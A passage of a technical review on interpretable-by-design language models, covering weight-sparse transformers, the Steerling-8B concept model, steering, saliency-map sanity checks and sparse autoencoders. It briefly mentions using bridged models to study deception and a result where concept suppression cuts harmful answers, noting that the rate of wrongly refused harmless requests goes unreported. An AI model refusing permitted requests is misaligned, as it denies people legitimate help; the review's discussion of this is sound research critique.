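An attention head in a later layer then brings this information to the end of the string. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can attend to. It gives each of those tokens a share of attention proportional to e^(query × key), then sums the values weighted by these shares. In this circuit, the query is constant, the key comes from the "any quote" channel, and the value comes from the "which quote" channel.

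Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 4 and the key is 2 at the opening quote, and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening quote gets e⁴ˣ², or 2,981, and each other token gets e⁰, or 1, so the opening quote's share is 2,981 / 3,001, or 99 per cent. If the value there is +1, for a double quote, the head outputs about 0.99, which raises the probability of a closing double quote. If the value is −1, the head raises the probability of a closing single quote.

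The circuit still does the task when every other node is fixed at its average, and the full model fails when the circuit alone is removed. However, the circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task accounts for only 9 of them. Across all the training text, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as a good example and say that other nodes are less consistent.

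### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head with a query close to zero attends equally to every token, so it outputs the average of the detector over the text so far. A second head closes two brackets if this average is above a threshold.

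An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. With an invented threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2, wrong |

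Gao and colleagues found both failures in the full, unpruned model. A stray bracket in a comment made it close a flat list with two brackets. As nested lists grew longer, the probability of the right answer fell together with the activation that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This result is the best evidence in the paper that reading a circuit can be useful, because the prediction was about inputs outside the task and about the whole model. It is weaker evidence that dense models count brackets in the same way, since other counting methods could also fail on long lists.

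To make the circuit readable, the researchers removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers interpreted three circuits in all, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type.

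### The frontier and the cost of computing with zeros

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of the dense model with the same pretraining loss. A better method of finding circuits in dense models might narrow the gap, since Arora and colleagues found much smaller ones when they measured neurons differently.

The sparse models on Gao and colleagues' chart of the frontier have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. For a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. The larger model has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Training on more text also lowers the loss, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

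Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that the fastest units on a chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and generally can't be used for weights scattered among zeros. On an Nvidia H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do only about 60 trillion. Training also requires computing updates for the zero weights, in case some of them should become nonzero again.

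Gao and colleagues think that better software could make sparse models more efficient, but never as efficient as dense ones, and that sparse models are unlikely to match the capabilities of the best systems. They propose building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and then checking frontier models for the patterns they find in those models. Even that would be a large step, because they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this limit as a challenge in November 2026.

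### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models might help to explain dense models even if they can't compete with them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and back. Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

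The researchers then gave a four-layer dense model code containing a double-quoted string. In the sparse model they found a channel for the type of quote and worked out how its activation would differ if the string were single-quoted. They translated this difference through the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second test they edited a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, and the effect was smaller.

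These results come from two hand-picked channels in one small model, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. If an edit works, the translated direction influences the dense model's answer, but the dense model could still compute that answer through a different circuit. Researchers could train a bridged model only on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything the dense model does.

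### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit with only nine edges is atypical, since the average circuit on the frontier chart has hundreds or thousands. Even a perfect account of all 20 tasks would cover little of what a model does with ordinary code. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

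A small circuit may also misrepresent how the model does the task it was found on. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model in two of three tasks, and in the third only some of the sparse models did. Drori then invented a nonsense task, where the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers about 95 per cent probability. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Removing selected nodes had created a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

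Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". The two people in the examples used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was not simply reversing the second person's. But pruning from different random starts often found circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

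Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have had about 100 nodes. The results therefore don't refute the string-closing circuit, but they do show that trying only to make circuits smaller can lead to worse explanations. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits fail a stricter test, which gives each supposedly irrelevant node activations from random training text instead of its average.

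Comparisons between circuits have a similar weakness. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in short logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero seemed to use largely the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. Anyone claiming that sparse and dense models share a circuit, as the bridges are meant to make possible, would have to show that the result doesn't depend on choices such as how to break ties and whether to compare heads or connections.

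### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters across text like the model's training data, rather than on hand-picked tasks. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to another language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python tests, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

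To score a test, they removed the weight everywhere except where the test was true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed − original loss)

They also calculated the inverse, the same quantity with the weight restored only where the test was false. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Removing the "import" weight raised the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring it only at "import" and "from" eliminated this increase, while restoring it everywhere else did not reduce it. A weight passed if its best test had a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and was true for at most half of all tokens.

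| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense general model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of a sample of nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same design and training text. On the strictest measure, about six times as many weights passed in the sparse story model as in the other. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but not the order of the four models.

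Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are self-explanatory, so the great majority of all weights in the sparse models have an explanation. Most of these explained weights are zero, meaning that the connection doesn't exist. Of the sampled nonzero weights, 85 per cent failed the strictest test even in the best model. Some of them may have a clear role that the tests could not capture, since the tests were based only on nearby tokens and not on meaning. Even a description that passes identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

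The study also revisited the two quote detectors from the string-closing circuit. Most of their input weights had good descriptions on ordinary code, but the descriptions of two weights scored only 0.00 and 0.34 out of 1. A neuron that seemed to detect digits had separate inputs for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, which a label based on the neuron's activations would not have shown.

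### Adding sparsity to larger models

Sheng and Fu's models have about 416 million weights, so the version with 75 per cent of them set to zero keeps roughly 100 million. That is more than Gao and colleagues' models have, but proof steps are a much narrower subject than Python, and Sheng and Fu do not claim that the whole model is readable. Other attempts at larger scale start from a trained dense model, which avoids most of the computation that sparse training requires.

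Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further with a penalty on the number of links between tokens in the attention layers. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44 per cent of these links. Its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 nats, which means it typically gave the correct token roughly 4 per cent less probability. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. The feed-forward layers stayed dense, so the method simplifies how information moves between tokens but doesn't simplify the neurons.

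Another approach is to rewrite the weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each table of weights W with a product of two mostly empty tables:

W ≈ A × B

This creates new units between the two tables, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward tables in GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90 nats at first and 3.44 after they adjusted the remaining weights. A sparse model of about the same size trained from scratch reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the rewriting. The 21 million figure excludes the text OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2. The two models' circuits were of similar quality on two tasks, and the rewritten model's were better on the other two.

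Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model, but replaced only one of its tables. The circuits they found in it had fewer edges than those from rival methods. Fewer edges don't guarantee readable units. Yan and colleagues looked closely at only six units in GPT-2, all from a task about comparing numbers, and four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements.

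*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of neurons active at once instead of the number of weights. It reports that making the layers moderately wider can offset the accuracy lost to extreme sparsity. If this also holds for large models, limiting active neurons would take less compute than removing weights.

Deleting weights from a trained network, known as pruning, does not seem to simplify its circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found no simpler circuits in image classifiers after pruning. The paper's proposed explanation is that pruning removes connections only after training has organised the computation densely, whereas training with sparse connections can organise the computation around them. Training the same classifiers with sparse weights from the start would test this.

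## Language models that pass predictions through named concepts

A sparse language model has fewer connections, but people still have to work out what each part does. Other designers start with a list of named concepts, as in a concept bottleneck, and make the model express its last internal state in terms of them. A person can read the final step, from concepts to the next token, but the layers that produce the internal state are the same as in an ordinary language model.

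### Word senses and news topics

John Hewitt and colleagues introduced Backpack language models in 2023. These models learn 16 lists of numbers, called sense vectors, for each word. A transformer calculates how much each sense of each earlier word should count, and the prediction depends only on the weighted sum of the senses, so each sense's contribution can be calculated exactly. A Backpack with 170 million weights matched the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million. The senses aren't named in advance, so people have to guess what each one does from the words it makes more likely.

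In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues used named concepts that ChatGPT suggested for particular tasks, such as sorting reviews or news stories. The news concepts included world, sport, business and technology. A list like that is far too short for a model that has to write about any subject. Aya Ismail and colleagues had dealt with incomplete lists in 2024 by giving generative models extra, unnamed concepts to represent whatever the named ones left out.

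### A hidden state in three parts

Guide Labs, a company that Ismail co-founded, scaled up this idea in Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. The company announced the model in February 2026 in *Steerling-8B* and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), in June. In August, the model was still the largest public language model interpretable by design, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

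Most language models write one token after another. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, starts from a block of up to 64 hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It learned to do this by reconstructing text with a random share of the tokens each replaced by a marker meaning "hidden". Guide Labs also uses the marker to estimate which words of a prompt mattered, since the model has learned to treat it as missing information.

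For each position, the transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would turn h straight into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 known concepts, which Guide Labs named before training, and 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. Every concept also has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers, its embedding. The state is then rebuilt as

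rebuilt state = (known activations × embeddings) + (discovered activations × embeddings) + residual

where the residual is whatever part of h the concepts did not reproduce. The output layer is linear, meaning that a token's score is the dot product of the rebuilt state with that token's list of weights. The score therefore splits into one term per concept:

contribution of a concept to a token = activation × (embedding · token's weights)

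In this invented example, the model is completing "My landlord kept my" and only two words are possible. "Match" is the dot product in the brackets.

| Part of the state | Activation | Match with "deposit" | Match with "bicycle" | Added to "deposit" | Added to "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenancy law | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Known: personal belongings | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
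| Discovered, no name | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Residual | – | – | – | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The model gives "deposit" a probability of 82 per cent. If a user sets the activation of tenancy law to zero, the score for "deposit" falls by 2.7 points to 0.8, while the score for "bicycle" stays at 2.0. The probability of "deposit" drops to 23 per cent. The user could have calculated the new probability from the table without running the model again.

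This exactness follows from how the residual is defined. It is h minus the two concept sums, so the rebuilt state always equals h, as Guide Labs notes in an appendix. If the model had computed an activation of 0 for tenancy law instead of 0.9, the residual would have added 2.9 to "deposit" instead of 0.2, and the total would still have been 3.5. Suppressing the concept changes the answer only because the program keeps the residual at its old value. The table's arithmetic would be correct even if the concepts meant nothing, so training has to make them meaningful.

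### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

Training needed text labelled with concepts. No suitable collection existed, so Guide Labs built one with a pipeline called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and an open language model, Mistral Small, gave each passage 10 to 15 free-form tags, producing about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted these into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs then removed incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, such as "Mindfulness and relaxation", but about 80 describe tone and a few dozen cover references to groups of people. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts and labelled 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

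The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. The program therefore combines the activations across the passage:

P(concept occurs) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With three tokens and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93, so one high activation is enough to make the result high.

People mostly found the names sensible. In one study, eight annotators saw lists of words typical of a concept and rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72. The study covered only 34 concepts and did not test the labelling, which is weaker. When Mistral Small rated the finished labels against new passages, they averaged 2.94, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". Human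 ratings of earlier stages were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so the labels may be somewhat better than their average suggests.

### Keeping the concepts meaningful

Training minimises four losses together. One is for predicting hidden tokens and another is for matching the concept labels. The other two train the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, without duplicating them. Early in training, the output layer receives the true labels instead of the model's own activations. The share of true labels later falls to half and then to zero. Guide Labs does this to limit leakage, which also affects concept bottlenecks for images.

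In a trial with a smaller model of about 1.5 billion weights, good performance did not ensure that the concepts' names stayed accurate. Phasing out the true labels completely early in training did not affect benchmark scores. But a measure of how well the tokens most strongly associated with each concept fitted its name stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when half the labels stayed.

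*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design that had no residual, so everything had to pass through concepts. Another trial later measured how this strict bottleneck affected accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings, the version without a residual scored about 31 per cent and the version with one scored about 36, while guessing would score 25. Guide Labs kept the residual and randomly dropped parts of it during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

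### The price in compute

To measure what the concept layer costs, Guide Labs trained four families of small models. Two were autoregressive, meaning that they write one token after another, and two were diffusion models. One family of each type had the concept layer and the other did not. For each of four compute budgets, the researchers trained several sizes of model, found the size with the lowest loss and fitted a curve of the form

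lowest loss = a × (compute)^−α

| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Guide Labs concludes that concepts impose a small offset that stays fixed as scale increases. The compute budgets tested run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a fiftyfold range rather than the "three orders of magnitude" stated in the report. The budgets for ordinary and concept models overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations.

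The fits also show the gap narrowing as compute grows. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the diffusion models' loss by about 15 per cent with concepts and 11 per cent without. If these trends continued, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, which isn't credible because a model whose rebuilt state equals h can't compute anything that an ordinary model couldn't. Guide Labs sensibly explains the narrowing by the fact that the concept list stays the same size while the transformer grows. The concept layer makes up 89 per cent of the smallest model's weights but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's, so it puts small models at a greater disadvantage.

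The fits can turn a gap in loss into extra compute. To bring a diffusion model with concepts down to an ordinary model's loss, its compute has to rise by a factor of

(loss with concepts / loss without)^(1/0.072)

Each extra 1 per cent of loss therefore takes about 15 per cent more compute to remove. Guide Labs lists the exponents but not the offset in nats. Its fitted line puts the loss with concepts at about 3.6 nats for 10²⁰ operations. If the gap there were 0.1 nats, closing it would take about 47 per cent more compute, and if it were 0.2 nats, about 2.2 times as much. The scales of the loss charts suggest a gap nearer 0.2 nats, though this is a rough estimate. If it is right, "small" understates the extra compute needed, though the multiplier is probably lower for large models.

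Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest amount used in the experiment. Extrapolating from the small models gave a fairly good forecast of its loss, 2.61 nats compared with an actual 2.72. But there is no ordinary model trained with the same data and compute, so nobody has measured how much the named concepts increase the loss at full size.

### Reading the benchmark table

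Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The last column excludes one of these benchmarks, GSM8K, which consists of school-level arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | GSM8K | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
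| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six peers average 57.8, about six points more than Steerling-8B, and the best of them scores almost 16 points more. Steerling-8B beats the two weakest peers, but it comes last if GSM8K is excluded.

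Much of Steerling-8B's GSM8K score comes from a late change in its training data. The model scored 14.0 per cent after 1.2 trillion tokens of general training. Guide Labs then trained it on another 150 billion tokens, about a tenth from a mathematics collection and a fifth computer code, and the score rose to 44.4 per cent. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek therefore reflects differences in training data and provides no evidence about the concept layer. Such training is a legitimate way to improve a model, and some of the peers had similar training.

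All the peers used more compute than Steerling-8B, which makes its scores more respectable. LLaDA is the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice as much compute. It scores ten points higher, but some of that gap may come from a training mistake rather than from the concepts. Guide Labs found that it had hidden too many tokens in the second half of training, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the extra training restored it. The table shows that a model with a concept layer can perform like a modest open model from 2023, but it can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effects of differences in data, compute and training mistakes.

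### Measures from the same company

Guide Labs also reports that its models become easier to understand as they grow. It tracked four measures in the small models, all of which improved with compute, and used them to forecast Steerling-8B's results.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and discovered concepts | lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
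| Share of token scores that comes from concepts | higher | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Fit between a concept's favourite tokens and its name, from 1 to 5 | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The company chose these measures, and training directly rewards the first two, so their improvement is unsurprising. Training also encourages improvement on the third by penalising what the concepts fail to reproduce. The fourth is the most interesting, because the main training losses don't connect a concept's name to particular tokens. A short later phase did reward that connection, but the score only rose from 3.73 to 3.77. However, Mistral Small, which rates the fit, also wrote the tags and named the concepts, and none of the measures tests whether a person can predict what the model will do.

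The 87.6 per cent is easy to misread because it includes discovered concepts as well as named ones. In the landlord example, concepts supply 3.3 of the 3.5 points for "deposit", or 94 per cent, but named concepts supply only 2.9. In a real prediction, the named share could be much smaller. People can label discovered concepts afterwards, and *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports some that are easy to describe, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. These labels are post hoc explanations and, like other such explanations, may not fit.

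### Whether the concepts cause the answer

The transformer below the concept layer contains about 96 per cent of the weights and is as opaque as any other transformer. Guide Labs accepts this, and describes inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", which doesn't extend to every neuron or attention head.

The guarantee is more useful for some questions than for others. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the instruction-tuned model advised spreading the risk, and the leading concepts were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These concepts describe the topic of the answer and would probably also have been active if the model had recommended buying the stock, so they don't explain why it gave that advice.

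A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that training a model to produce the right concept scores may only make it look interpretable, while something else determines the answer. The user who posted the announcement on Hacker News, adebayoj, answered a related criticism there by saying that the architecture and the loss force the model to connect its outputs to concepts.

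The reply is partly right. A concept's term is part of the token's score, but the residual can make up for any error in the concepts, so the architecture alone does little to make the model rely on them. Better evidence comes from a test in which Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model. This had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the concepts together must carry most of the information. The test doesn't show that the named concepts do, because the discovered concepts were trained to fill in whatever the named ones missed. Removing the discovered concepts as well would show how much the named ones carry.

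### Steering and suppressing concepts

If the concepts affect the model's output, changing them should change the text in the expected way. Guide Labs steers the model towards a concept by adding the concept's embedding to the hidden states in several of the transformer's layers. The change passes through the opaque part of the model, so the simple arithmetic of the landlord example no longer predicts the result.

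Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Mistral Small scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for how well it read. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The technical report describes a later test on 72 concepts that also tried putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead.

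| Method | Concept score | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. At first, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model further, in four short phases with concepts added to its hidden states, and steering improved. Steering expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but the text reads worse, and the overall scores are about equal.

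Suppressing a concept can also raise the scores of unrelated words. Subtracting a concept about publishing lowered the scores of "ISBN" and "Penguin", as intended, but raised those of words the concept had been lowering, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs now lowers the scores of only the tokens that a concept favours.

*Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports the company's main result on correcting a model's behaviour. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as instructions for making weapons, the unmodified model gave harmful responses 80 per cent of the time. Suppressing the concepts active in those responses reduced the rate to 29 per cent, as did replacing the model's activations with the pattern for "I cannot help with that". Guide Labs says this beats ordinary retraining on 10,000 corrected examples, but the retrained model was a LLaMA model, so the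 difference could be due to the model rather than the method.

Copying the pattern of a refusal also doesn't require anyone to find out why the model gave a harmful answer. It makes the model refuse, and someone still has to decide which prompts should trigger it. The 29 per cent would be more informative alongside the share of harmless requests that the same method causes the model to refuse.

As part of the audit, Guide Labs retrieves the training passages most similar to an output. On Hacker News, adebayoj described this as finding the training data that caused the output. According to the technical report, the passages are only similar to the output and may not have influenced it. Deleting them might therefore not fix a faulty output.

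### An independent test on medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing concepts could correct a model's failure to recognise medical hazards. They gave Steerling-8B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model recognised 51 of the hazards. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between the hazards the model had caught and those it had missed, then changed those activations in the concept layer.

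They report the corrections for the 132 hazards that a doctor had written as test cases. The model had detected 47 of them and missed 85.

| Change to the concept layer | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| 20 hazard concepts set to high values from correct cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

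Every change lost more correct detections than it gained. Changing the hazard concepts was no better than changing random ones, and the difference was well within chance. Oddly, setting hazard concepts to zero made the model notice more hazards. The edits seem to have disturbed the answers in general without changing what caused the mistakes.

The test disadvantaged Steerling-8B in some ways. The public version was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and a program judged its free-form answers by looking for keywords. Basu and colleagues describe the concept list as medical, but only about 8 per cent of it concerns medicine. They also chose concepts by how their activations differed between cases, without using the exact contributions the design provides. A fairer test could use those contributions and the instruction-tuned version, which Madsen, Ismail and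 colleagues (2026) cover in the August edition of the technical report.

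## Explaining a network after training and what the explanation loses

Concept layers and sparse weights change a network to make part of it readable, which usually lowers its accuracy or requires more compute. A post hoc explanation leaves the most accurate network unchanged, but the explanation itself may be wrong, and users may not notice.

### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by how much they matter to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a function of two inputs:

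f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and −1, the map assigns 3 to the first input and −1 to the second. Replacing them with random weights of 0.2 and 1.5 changes the map to 0.2 and 1.5.

They applied this reasoning to whole networks by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map of a bird photograph looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned.

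Some popular maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed this test. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, from the score back to the pixels, and discards negative values on the way. This produces sharp pictures that tend to follow outlines. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, would also outline the bird, and a user could easily take the outline as a sign that the network had recognised it. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test, all the methods that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

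*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a photograph shows one object, that object may stand out in any map, even if the network has learned nothing. Its experiments used images with several objects, and one network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Each network's map highlighted the object that determined its answer, and neither map looked like the one from a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test as easily as the ordinary gradient.

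The objection is a good defence of guided backpropagation, but it doesn't make the maps much safer to use. The researchers knew which object the map should highlight in the engineered images, but people want a map of an ordinary photograph because nobody knows what the correct one looks like.

Passing the original test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful. The test can expose a map that doesn't depend on the network's weights, but even a meaningless pattern computed from the weights would change when they were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its own maps changed a great deal in this test and took this to suggest that they highlight what the model really uses, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

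*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many regions without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

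### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

Saliency maps point to parts of the input. Sparse autoencoders instead describe what a network represents partway through its computation. An autoencoder takes a list of activations, x, and converts it into a much longer list of feature activations, z, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here W₁, W₂, b and c are learned, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. In the standard version, training minimises

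|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Suppose x is (3.1, 3.9), λ is 0.1, and three features are available, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two features with activations of 3.1 and 3.9 rebuilds x exactly, but the activations add up to 7, so the loss is 0.70. Using only the third, with an activation of 5, gives (3, 4). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.50, for a loss of 0.52. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the single feature, because the loss is designed to allow some error in exchange for a shorter description.

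The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate every activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this at OpenAI by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from a late layer of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Without precautions, up to 90 per cent of the features in their trial autoencoders stopped activating. With them, the share fell to 7 per cent in the largest autoencoder.

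### A reconstruction worth a tenth of GPT-4

To measure what an autoencoder misses, researchers run the model with the reconstruction x̂ in place of x and see how much the pretraining loss rises. Many papers express the result as a share of the loss recovered:

(loss with activations set to zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activations set to zero − original loss)

For the GPT-4 autoencoder, this share was 98.2 per cent. Almost any reconstruction looks good on this measure, because the comparison is with setting a whole layer's output to zero, which ruins a model's predictions. For example, invented losses of 12.00 nats for zeros, 2.00 for the original and 2.18 for the reconstruction also give 98.2 per cent. In that example, the rise of 0.18 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 16 per cent less probability.

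Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. The two figures differ so much, despite describing the same autoencoder, because a tenfold increase in compute reduces a large model's loss only slightly.

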